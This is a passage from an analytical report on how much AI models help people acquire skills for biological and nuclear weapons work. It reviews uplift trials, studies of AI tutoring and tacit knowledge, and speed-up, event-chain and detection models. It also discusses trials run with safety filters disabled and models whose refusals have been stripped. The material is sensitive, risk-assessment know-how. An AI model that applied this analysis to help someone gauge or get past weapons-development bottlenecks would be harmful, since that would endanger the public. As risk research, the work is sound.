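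A novice can submit a model's answer unchanged when the task is entirely on a computer, but has to carry it out by hand in a lab. For computer tasks, the model's own score may therefore be a better guide to the risk than the score of a novice using the model, because the novice adds little and sometimes makes the result worse.

### Smaller trials and trials with trained biologists

The ten-person Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues found a difference in the same direction as the Active Site trial. On the first attempt, one of the five people with only internet access completed the procedure, compared with three of the five who also had ChatGPT o1. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the paper reports success for three of five in the internet group and four of five in the AI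 group, but its description of who succeeded accounts for only two in the internet group. Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much the AI contributed.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-only model that replaced it was more reliable, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should focus on how AI helps or misleads people rather than on statistical significance.

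Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a study of 33 participants in which PhD-level biologists planned virology work. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic reported a ratio of 1.97 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, but the tasks and the people may have differed, so the drop doesn't show that AI became less useful. Even the best plans in the Mythos Preview study were not fully workable, and Anthropic, which sells the model, designed the test. Still, the study shows that AI can help people with doctorates a lot, at least with planning.

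Two studies from 2024 had more reassuring results. RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack with or without a model, and found no significant difference in the plans. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found small gains that could have been chance. Those models are now several generations old, and some of RAND's participants ran into refusals, so the findings are mainly of historical interest.

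### Whether the results hold for newer models

All the controlled trials of practical work used models from 2025 or earlier. Such trials are slow to run. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the experiment ended, and by December 2026 the models it used were well over a year old.

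Newer models know more. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real risks. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested an unreleased model that outscored every human expert on a virology test. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined also avoided several mistakes that earlier models made. These results suggest that a repeat of the 2025 trial would find more uplift, but they are evidence about models, and the trial showed a gap between what a model knows and what a novice can do with it.

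Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but no repeat with late-2026 models appears to have been published. The closest thing to one is a demonstration of LabOS, a system from researchers at Stanford and Princeton that uses smart glasses to monitor the wearer's work and warn of mistakes before they happen. OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), a column on a South Korean news site, reports that people who had never been in a laboratory produced data from an advanced cell experiment within a week, and that the Stanford professor in charge couldn't tell it from an experienced researcher's. If that holds up, it is direct evidence about tacit knowledge, because the system corrects hand movements that can't be observed in a text conversation. But the column mentions no comparison group and relies on the developers' own account. A controlled trial of such a system would be more informative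 than another trial of text conversations.

Cost may not be the main obstacle to newer trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing a second model on the same recruits would add little. According to METR's analysis, the shortage is of people who can organise such studies. It suggests running one about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do.

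### Refusals

The Active Site trial ran with the models' safety filters switched off, so it measured how much the models could help someone who had bypassed them. An ordinary customer today would get less help. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the public version, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model.

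In the computer-based study, the filters stayed on, and 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That goes a little too far, because participants may have had problems they didn't mention, and the study's exam-style questions look less suspicious than a request for help with a weapon. The models in the study also predate the stricter filters on models such as Fable 5.2.

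Refusals could therefore make the practical uplift from today's public models smaller, possibly much smaller, than from the same models without filters. But a trial of mid-2025 models without filters probably understates the help available to someone who removes the refusals from a recent downloadable model.

### Novices or experts?

Some critics of the Active Site trial think it studied the wrong people. They expect models to give experts dangerous help long before they can help novices, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. By the time a trial showed that undergraduates could build viruses with a model's help, skilled people would have had such help for years. Known attackers have often been skilled. University graduates ran Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes, and American investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks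 of 2001.

People who worry more about novices than experts point out that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could. A country with 300 million inhabitants and 200,000 biology PhDs would then have about 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would have a doctorate in biology. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is possible, since a novice's chance of success from start to finish may be so close to zero that even a large multiple of it would be tiny. The calculation also assumes that people with doctorates are as likely as anyone else to want to commit mass murder, and that everyone works alone, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo can recruit people with the skills it lacks.

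The evidence on who gains more from AI is thin and somewhat contradictory. In OpenAI's 2024 study, AI raised the accuracy of PhD biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by only 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In the Active Site trial, prior experience in biology made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but no participant had much experience, so the trial could hardly have detected one. In the tests of Mythos 5.2, a team of experts produced the highest-rated report, according to passages thezvi quotes from Anthropic's system card. But Anthropic reportedly found in June 2026 that teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better than teams of specialists, which suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge in people with general training.

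People with some training, between novices and experts, may be the most important group. Chan and colleagues think that somebody with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a complete novice, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", one of the thresholds it uses to decide on safeguards. Such people are far more numerous than virologists and need less help than the novices in the Active Site trial. This group also includes graduates with laboratory experience in a different speciality, like the head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme.

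Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of AI with trained biologists doing lab work. According to a METR publication, such trials would probably be considerably harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, their tasks are closer to real danger, and success at something new is harder to define than success at a standard procedure. Experts also differ so much in skill that two small groups would rarely be comparable. One way around this is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results.

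## Does AI teach know-how, or only lend answers?

Participants in the Active Site trial kept their AI models until the last day, so nobody knows what they could have done without them. Someone who has learned cell culture can probably do it again next year, while someone who only followed a model's instructions may be stuck as soon as the model refuses or makes a mistake. Researchers have to test people without the AI to tell the difference, and they have mostly done this in schools and universities.

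### What students learn with AI

One of the most favourable results for AI tutoring comes from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, gave 194 students two lessons in consecutive weeks, one on surface tension and one on fluid flow. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and the other in class, where students worked through problems with a teacher's help. The median test score rose from 2.75 before the lessons to 3.5 after class and 4.5 after the AI tutor, so students gained more than twice as much with the tutor. They also spent less time with it, a median of 49 minutes compared with about 60 in class.

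The AI tutor's advantage may be smaller than that. The researchers had 174 final scores from the classroom lessons but only 142 from the lessons at home, and if weaker students were more likely to skip the home lesson, the tutor would look better than it was. The abstract of the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), replaced "more than twice as much" with "significantly more". The students also took the tests straight after the lessons, so the scores don't measure how much they remembered later. Still, a Brookings overview of four recent randomised trials of AI tutoring reports substantial gains in all four.

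The Harvard tutor also differed a lot from an ordinary chatbot. GPT-4 made mistakes in physics, so Kestin and colleagues gave the tutor complete worked solutions and had it take students through each problem in order. According to KQED, they told it to reveal one step at a time and to encourage students to try a problem before showing the answer. Much of the know-how therefore came from physics teachers. A person trying to learn a dangerous technology alone has no expert to prepare the tutor.

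In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. PsyPost reports that it took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students used a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while others used a tutor instructed to protect their learning.

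During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version of the AI and 127% higher with the guarded tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, because many had used it as a "crutch". Students who had used the guarded tutor largely avoided this loss, but their large advantage in practice also disappeared. Performance with AI was therefore a very poor guide to what students could do alone. Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

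Neither trial closely resembles an adult teaching themselves a technical subject. Anand and Idan (2026) came closer in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asking 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use anything except language models, including textbooks, videos and classmates. Everyone then took a multiple-choice exam with one page of notes.

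The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the exam and the other group 48%, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). This is roughly half the effect that Kestin and colleagues estimated for their tutor. Twenty people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group. Anand and Idan think that AI kept people motivated, which could matter more than an eight-point difference in scores to someone facing months of study alone. But the uneven dropout makes the scores harder to compare. The subject was also language models, so the ChatGPT group spent nine hours or more using an example of what they were studying.

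Anand and Idan also compared novices, who had answered fewer than 8 of 15 questions correctly beforehand, with more advanced learners. Skill in using AI, meaning the ability to ask precise questions, check the answers and follow up, significantly predicted who would gain most from AI, but prior knowledge alone didn't. Novices gained more than advanced learners if they had this skill, and much less if they didn't. This finding needs replicating, because Anand and Idan describe their measure of the skill inconsistently, first as a self-assessment and later as something they inferred from behaviour.

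Some of the novices with ChatGPT had to study for an extra hour a day, but they scored no better than the other novices with ChatGPT (37% against 38%). Another group received a list of essential topics in a recommended order and scored 45%, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, not knowing what to ask held beginners back more than lack of time did.

A University of Pennsylvania study of a Python course, described by The Hechinger Report, had a similar result. All students used the same AI tutor, but some received practice problems in a personalised order of difficulty. Those students did better and practised about twice as long, and the researchers think they did better because they were more engaged. Newcomers gained more from the personalised order than students who already knew some Python.

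Extra practice also helped in a fractions trial reported by FutureEd. The students who did best had an AI tutor and, after any mistake, had to correctly answer three questions in a row on the same skill. A week later, they scored about three percentage points higher than students who used conventional software.

Left to themselves, many students use AI to practise less. FutureEd reports that by late 2025 the average time spent on a mathematics word problem had fallen by 31% among high-school students and 27% among college students, while time on graphing problems stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that some students now spend only seconds on a word problem because AI answers it for them.

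Better models may not change this by much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and the stronger ChatGPT-4. It suggests that the coursework rarely required more than the older model could do. That explanation might not hold for an advanced technical field, where the older model would have given more wrong answers.

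AI can help people learn faster when it makes them do the work, but doing the work for them can leave them worse off. How much time it saves is much less certain. Kestin and colleagues measured a saving of eleven minutes on an hour's lesson, which is very little evidence of how much time AI would save on a skill that takes years to learn.

### When dependence matters

Teachers want students to be able to work without AI, but someone who wants to produce something may not care whether they can, as long as the AI stays available. A company can close an account or tighten its filters, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that a user has already downloaded.

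Relying on a model is still a weakness if it makes mistakes that the user can't recognise, as the models sometimes did in the Active Site trial. It is also a weakness when the work needs quick judgment, because a novice may not notice a problem and so won't ask about it. Copying the model's answers can be enough on a computer, but work in a laboratory or a factory also takes skill that a model may or may not be able to teach.

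### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Everyone in this dispute accepts that weapons work requires a great deal of unwritten knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had not expected.

Sceptics about AI argue that people can gain know-how only through practice and contact with skilled people. The record of state nuclear programmes gives them some support. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost always relied on their own scientists, but that many of the first generation had trained abroad. South Africa sent postgraduates to foreign nuclear facilities, and five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. By Hymans's count, South Africa then built a weapon in five years, faster than any other state that started after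 1970.

Contact with skilled people clearly helps, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker. The Manhattan Project had nobody to learn from, most of the states in Kemp's study developed enrichment without outside help, and many novices in the Active Site trial learned cell culture without a teacher. All of these people practised, however, so the evidence that practice is necessary is much stronger.

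The sceptics' argument also assumes that a model can't supply what practice and contact supply. Allison and Herzog (2025) dispute this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, arguing that models trained on scientific papers, simulation data and technical manuals may be able to guide less experienced staff through the work, and so lower the tacit knowledge barrier. This wouldn't require a purpose-built nuclear model, because companies already have a commercial reason to make general models good at all of science. Allison and Herzog think that, in the worst case, the best systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

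That worst case is a forecast. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that models often have narrow expertise and can be less reliable than human researchers. They cite several other works, including a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey of RAND, to support their view that models as early as GPT-4 were potentially useful for building weapons of mass destruction. Their article contains no experiment on whether a model can teach a practical skill.

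Montgomery, another scholar of nuclear proliferation, is more sceptical and looks at organisations rather than individuals. In Allison and Herzog's summary, the argument is that states may struggle to absorb AI into their nuclear programmes, just as weak institutions, complexity and missing tacit knowledge slowed their use of earlier technologies. Allison and Herzog reply that those technologies were mostly specialised hardware, whereas AI is a general commercial product that many people in any country will already know how to use. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts became the core of the military's drone operations.

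The Ukrainian racers were valuable because they already had tacit knowledge from years of flying drones. The equivalent for a nuclear programme would be people who have spent years using AI for difficult engineering. Such people are becoming more common, and the Texas A&M trial suggests that their skill matters. But their skill would not fix a programme like Iraq's, where the chief engineer was afraid to tell his superior how long the work would take. A leader who punishes engineers for being honest would probably also ignore accurate advice from an AI model.

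Spinardi (1998) writes in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people can always dispute what counts as tacit knowledge and how much it matters, and that their positions tend to follow their social interests. Weapon designers, for example, have a reason to stress judgment that only they can pass on.

### Can a model put unwritten skill into words?

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests Allison and Herzog's idea directly, although in mathematics teaching. The experiment used written conversations between tutors and primary-school children. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake and was paired with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide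 what the strategy is for.

Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking, which it listed as eight steps. The team then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, gave each person one of several sets of guidance or none, and asked them to reply to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies of the 456 people in the final sample from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. The table gives the average gap between their scores and the experts'.

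| Guidance the novices received | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Steps from interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Eight steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | −0.09 |

The interviews closed about half of the gap, while the steps extracted from the conversations closed all of it. This fits Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell, since the model learned more from what the tutors did than other researchers had learned by asking tutors. Whether extracted steps help also seems to depend on the model. In a related test where models wrote the replies themselves, the steps didn't help Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from March 2024, but helped two Claude models from late 2025.

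Most of the improvement was in tone, which makes the result less impressive. The novices with GPT-4o's eight steps wrote significantly more caring replies than those with the experts' steps, but not significantly more useful ones. One of the eight steps was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of these novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". Good tutors do this, but it is not specialist knowledge. GPT-4o's list of simple instructions was also easier to follow than the experts' version, which offered around ten options at each of two steps, so a clearer version of the experts' advice might have done just as well.

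Teaching by text is also an unusually easy case. Everything the tutor does is in the transcript, and the model could compare expert and novice replies to the same mistake hundreds of times. A reader can judge each reply within seconds. Cho and colleagues note that expert behaviour in mathematics tutoring is relatively observable and structured.

A machinist knows how hard to press, what a tool sounds like just before it breaks, and which surfaces to keep clean. Few workshops record any of this, and a mistake may not show up until weeks later. A model could learn from such work if someone recorded it along with the results. With film of an experienced crew and of Iran's technicians assembling centrifuges, for example, a model might have detected that only one group wore gloves. But film from a working plant may be as hard to get as help from an engineer who has worked in one. Weapon design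 would be even harder to learn this way, since very few people have ever mastered it and their records are secret.

*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* pools three randomised trials with 281 medical students who had no surgical experience. Students with an AI tutor did about as well as those with a human expert in a trial of 124 students, and better in another of 70. AI can therefore coach at least some manual skills.

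These trials were small and tested beginners, in a field where teachers already agree on what good performance looks like and have standard scales to grade it. LabOS, the system with smart glasses, applies a similar idea to laboratory work. Developers of a tutor for a rare or secret skill would first have to work out what good performance looks like, and they would need people who already have the skill.

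### Skill built into machines

Sometimes people don't need to learn a tacit skill because somebody has built it into a machine, as manufacturers did for the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. Similarly, physicists once struggled to build a cyclotron without help from someone who had worked with its inventor, but Dennis points out that companies can now buy a more advanced accelerator to make computer chips.

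The people who make these machines still need the skill, and users still have to notice when a result looks wrong. Good equipment also doesn't make the rest of the work easy, as the low completion rates in Active Site's fully equipped laboratory suggest.

Manufacturers have reason to build a skill into a machine when many customers want the result. Thousands of laboratories need to copy DNA, but very few organisations need parts for a nuclear weapon, and those that do can't order them openly. The equipment most likely to reduce the skill needed for nuclear work is therefore equipment that factories buy for other reasons. Kemp's account of the centrifuge fits this, because more states became able to build the machine as ordinary manufacturing tools improved. Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing and computer-controlled machining to go further, particularly when combined with AI that can advise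 on their use.

This would partly change the problem for governments. They can't easily stop a skilled person from teaching someone else, but they can require a licence for a machine and ask where it is going. Licensing only works for equipment on the control lists, and Allison and Herzog warn that some 3D printing already falls outside export controls.

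## How much does faster learning shorten the whole path?

How much time faster learning saves depends on how much of the project is learning. People who learn four times as fast with AI still have to obtain materials, put up buildings, and wait for equipment to arrive and tests to finish, so they don't finish the whole project four times as soon.

### The speed-up formula

Computer engineers have a formula for this, which they use to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only one part of it. They call it Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. It works for any job whose stages follow one another. If learning takes a fraction f of the total time, and AI makes the learning s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

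S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If the original time is 1, the stages other than learning take 1 − f, and AI doesn't change them. Learning used to take f and now takes f ÷ s, so the new total is (1 − f) + f ÷ s, and S is 1 divided by that total. However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), because the other stages still take 1 − f. If learning takes half of the original time, even instant learning would only double the speed.

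Wang (2026) gives an example from computer chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon*. If engineers spend 20% of a project writing a new design and AI makes them 20 times faster at it, the whole project goes only about 1.23 times faster. Making the writing instantaneous would raise that to 1.25. The 20% is illustrative, and Wang doesn't treat the calculation as an argument against large gains from AI, because AI may also speed up checking and debugging.

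*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who hand routine tasks to AI agents. The share of the work that is new enough to need human thought limits how much faster they can finish. People can also use the agents to take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing one sooner. A weapons programme might likewise keep its schedule and try more designs.

### Two actors with invented numbers

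Nobody appears to have measured f for a real weapons programme, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a skilled actor needs 12 months, 6 of them for learning, and a low-resource actor needs 120 months, 36 of them for learning. If AI makes both learn four times as fast, the skilled actor's learning falls to 1.5 months, for a total of 7.5 months, and the low-resource actor's learning falls to 9 months, for a total of 93.

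The gap between them shrinks from 108 months to 85.5, but the ratio between their times rises from 10 to 12.4. It could therefore be correct to say that AI had narrowed the gap or widened it, depending on the measure. The gap in months narrows whenever the low-resource actor has more months of learning to save. The ratio falls only if learning makes up a larger share of the low-resource actor's time than of the skilled actor's, and here it makes up 30% of the low-resource actor's time and 50% of the skilled actor's.

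Suppose a different low-resource actor can get everything the project needs but doesn't know how to use it. This actor needs 60 months, 48 of them for learning. With s = 4, the learning takes 12 months and the whole project takes 24, so the ratio of this actor's time to the skilled actor's falls from 5 to 3.2.

| Invented actor | Total now | Of which learning | Total if s = 2 | Total if s = 4 | Total with instant learning |
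|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 12 months | 6 months | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Low-resource, mostly short of material and equipment | 120 months | 36 months | 102 | 93 | 84 |
| Low-resource, mostly short of skill | 60 months | 48 months | 36 | 24 | 12 |

For the actor who is short of material and equipment, learning instantly saves only nine months more than learning four times as fast. A better AI model wouldn't change that actor's timetable much, but a supplier of the missing material might cut years from it.

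The example assumes that AI helps both actors equally, but a skilled engineer might have little left to learn from a model. If AI didn't help the skilled actor, that actor would still need 12 months, and the ratio of the first low-resource actor's time to the skilled actor's would fall from 10 to 7.75 instead of rising.

A fourfold speed-up is also generous for practical skills. The best estimate from the Active Site trial is that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task by 1.42. This converts to a speed-up of about the same size if the chance is small and success is equally likely in every week of trying. With s = 1.4, the first low-resource actor would need about 110 months instead of 120.

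### Several stages at once

AI may also help with stages other than learning. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a version of the formula in which each stage has its own speed-up:

S = 1 ÷ (w₁ ÷ s₁ + w₂ ÷ s₂ + …)

Each w is a stage's share of the original time, and each s is how much faster that stage has become. Suppose the first low-resource actor spends 60 of its 84 non-learning months building and running equipment and the other 24 obtaining material. If AI makes learning four times as fast and equipment work only 1.25 times as fast, perhaps by helping to find faults, the total falls from 120 months to 81. Faster learning saves 27 of those 39 months, and faster equipment work saves 12. A small speedup in a long stage can therefore save almost half as much time as a very large speedup in a shorter one.

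AI can also slow a stage down, making its speed-up less than 1. Wang mentions a randomised study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. A novice who spends weeks following a model's mistake also loses time. If bad advice made the learning take a quarter longer, the low-resource actor would need 129 months, nine more than without AI.

Union Carbide's 1964 forecasts give a rough idea of how large S might be for a state. The company expected knowledge of the American work to cut an industrial country's time to enrichment from eight years to five, and an intermediate country's from about nine years to about seven. Those are speed-ups of 1.6 and about 1.3, which happen to be close to those in the invented example. If the knowledge removed all the learning time, then learning made up about 38% of the industrial country's time and 22% of the intermediate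 country's. If it removed only some of the learning time, the shares were larger.

The percentages are no more reliable than those rough forecasts. They also leave out the non-industrial countries. The contractors thought these countries could not succeed at all without that knowledge, so no speed-up can be calculated for them.

### When the stages overlap

The formula assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. Most real projects overlap their stages, as the Americans did when they designed their weapon while others were still making the material for it. Wang points out that the time such a project takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before it.

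Suppose an actor spends 24 months learning while contractors spend 30 months building a plant, and then needs 12 months to run it (these numbers are also invented). The project takes 42 months, because the learning finishes before the building does. If AI cuts the learning to 6 months, the project still takes 42 months, and the learning finishes two years before the plant is ready. Using f = 24 ÷ 42 in the formula would wrongly give a total of 24 months.

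If the learning had taken 36 months instead, it would have been on the critical path and the project would have taken 48 months. Making the learning four times faster would save 6 months, because building would then determine the project's length, but the formula would give a saving of 27 months. The formula therefore tends to overestimate how much time faster learning saves when stages overlap.

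AI could also shorten a project by letting learning overlap with the other work, even if no one learned faster and the total amount of work stayed the same. If the first low-resource actor could begin the other work halfway through the 36 months of learning, perhaps because a model answered questions as they came up, the project would take 102 months instead of 120.

Much of the learning in real programmes can't overlap or speed up in this way, because people have to wait for the results they learn from. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine will run for a year has to wait a year. A better tutor wouldn't have shortened the time that American weapon designers spent waiting for test results.

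### Chains of steps

The speed-up formula ignores the chance that a project fails. Suppose a project has eight steps, each step succeeds half the time, and one failure ends the project. If success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, the chance of completing all eight is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 1.7%.

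Modest help at every step has made success more than four times as likely, but the project still fails 98 times out of 100. People tend to quote whichever figure supports their view of AI risk.

The increase is smaller if AI helps with only some steps. If it raises the chance of success on three of the eight from 50% to 60%, the overall chance goes from 0.4% to 0.7%. One very hard step also keeps the overall chance low. If the chance of obtaining fissile material were 1% instead of 50%, and AI raised the other seven steps to 60%, the overall chance would be 3.6 times as high, but it would only go from about 0.008% to 0.028%, and an attacker would still almost certainly fail.

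In this example, allowing a second attempt at each step raises the overall chance of success more than AI does. Without AI, someone who can try each step twice has a 75% chance at each and a 10% chance overall. With AI, the overall chance would be about 25%. People who learn faster also have time for more attempts before their money runs out or the police arrive.

### When the steps aren't independent

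Steps are rarely independent, because the same people carry them out. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%. But the competent groups complete all eight steps 43% of the time and the others almost never do, so the overall chance is about 21.5%, more than fifty times the 0.4% chance if the steps were independent.

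AI could then raise the average at every step without changing the overall chance of success. If it tripled the hopeless groups' chance at each step from 10% to 30%, the average would again rise to 60%. The overall chance would stay at 21.5%, because a group with a 30% chance at each step almost never gets through all eight.

The Active Site trial suggests that correlation between tasks matters in practice. If success on its three core tasks were independent, multiplying the success rates would give completion rates of 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, a sizeable advantage for AI. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three. The numbers are small, but five people in the internet group succeeded, compared with about one expected under independence. Participants who were good at one task, or who kept coming to the laboratory, were presumably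 more likely to finish the others.

Analysts of nuclear terrorism have used chains like this one for years, often as event trees, which lay out an attack as a sequence of steps and multiply the chances along each branch. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactors, where a valve fails at a steady rate and doesn't react to the engineer. Downes and Hobbs (2017) argue in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that it works badly when applied to people. They report that expert estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two.

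One problem with a fixed chain of steps is that attackers adapt. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, with a similar number of deaths. In a fixed chain, a blocked step counts as a failure, but the group might look for another route or do the steps in a different order. Groups also work in different conditions. Aum Shinrikyo was based in a rich country with a working police force, while al-Qaeda operated across borders, sometimes in states without effective security forces.

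Downes and Hobbs also object that analysts have to assume what they are trying to find out. They argue that nobody can estimate how likely a group is to try the black market for nuclear material without already understanding its whole strategy. Their example is a 2006 model by Bunn, who put the yearly chance of such an attempt at 30% and its chance of success at 20%, on the evidence that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had both tried and failed. The model gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade. No such attack followed, but the model had made that the more likely outcome, so it is only weak evidence against his estimate.

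Downes and Hobbs consider such models useful for organising thinking and finding where experts disagree, but they consider the probabilities misleading. Likewise, the eight-step chain shows that small gains can compound and that the result depends heavily on how the steps are related, but it can't be used to estimate the actual probability of any outcome.

More recent work on AI deals with some of these problems. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, a non-profit. In these models, the chance of each step depends on the steps before it. The models also separate four things that AI could change: how many actors try, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. In the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk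 Modeling* (2025), analysts first estimate the risk without AI and then how AI changes each factor.

Keeping the number of actors separate from their chance of success matters because AI could raise the total risk without making anyone more capable. If a model convinced twice as many groups to attempt a project but left each group's chance of success unchanged, the expected number of successes would double. In the cyber models, AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

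### How a shorter project affects secrecy

Faster learning also makes a project easier to keep secret, because other people have less time to notice it. Suppose the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project each year. A project of 120 months has a 35% chance of staying hidden to the end. If AI shortens it to 93 months, as in the first example, the chance rises to 44%. The skilled actor's project shrinks from 12 months to 7.5, which raises its chance from 90% to about 94%.

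The low-resource actor gains more here, even though the ratio between the two actors' times has grown. The example assumes that the project stays equally visible as it speeds up. A group that hired more people or bought more equipment to finish sooner might be easier to find.

### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog study how AI might change the chance of detecting a nuclear weapons programme, but leave out how long the programme takes. Their mathematical model describes a race between states that want to hide such a programme and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that want to find it. They describe the model as an aid to thinking, not a prediction.

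The model gives each side a score. Concealment, a state's ability to hide its work, starts at 20 points in 2025. Detection starts at 50. The difference between them, concealment minus detection, is an index that starts at −30. The points have no unit, and only the gap between the scores matters. Concealment then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

concealment = 120 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−g × t))

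Here t is the number of years since 2025, and g is how fast the technology improves. Allison and Herzog try three values of g. While the score is far below the ceiling, it doubles about every three years in "Limited AI" (g = 0.23), every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" (g = 0.33), and every seven months in "Transformative AI" (g = 1.19).

Detection improves in two jumps, by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 points in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose jumps because governments have tended to upgrade their methods after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

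The next step turns the gap into a chance of being caught:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The 0.1 is a minimum, since there is always some chance that a programme is discovered. The chance of detection is about 98% when concealment is 10 points behind, 55% when the scores are equal, and about 12% when concealment is 10 points ahead.

Finally, the model assumes that states start secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Multiplying this rate by the chance of escaping detection and summing over ten years gives an expected 0.17 undetected attempts for Limited AI, 0.26 for Disruptive AI and 0.40 for Transformative AI. If attempts occur at random, the chance of at least one undetected attempt within the decade is 16%, 23% and 33%, respectively.

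The article gives the formula for detection twice. Equation (2) has the wrong sign, which makes detection more likely as concealment improves. Equation (5), given here without its optional shift term, is the intended version, since only it fits the published results. With the sign in equation (2), Limited AI would be the most dangerous of the three cases and Transformative AI the safest.

### What drives the result

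In the model, the chance of detection falls from near certainty to 10% over a fairly narrow range, so practically no attempt escapes before concealment overtakes detection, and about 90% do afterwards. The expected number of undetected attempts is therefore close to 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, for each year that remains after that point.

| Case | Year in which concealment overtakes detection | 0.045 × years left in the decade | Published result |
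|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

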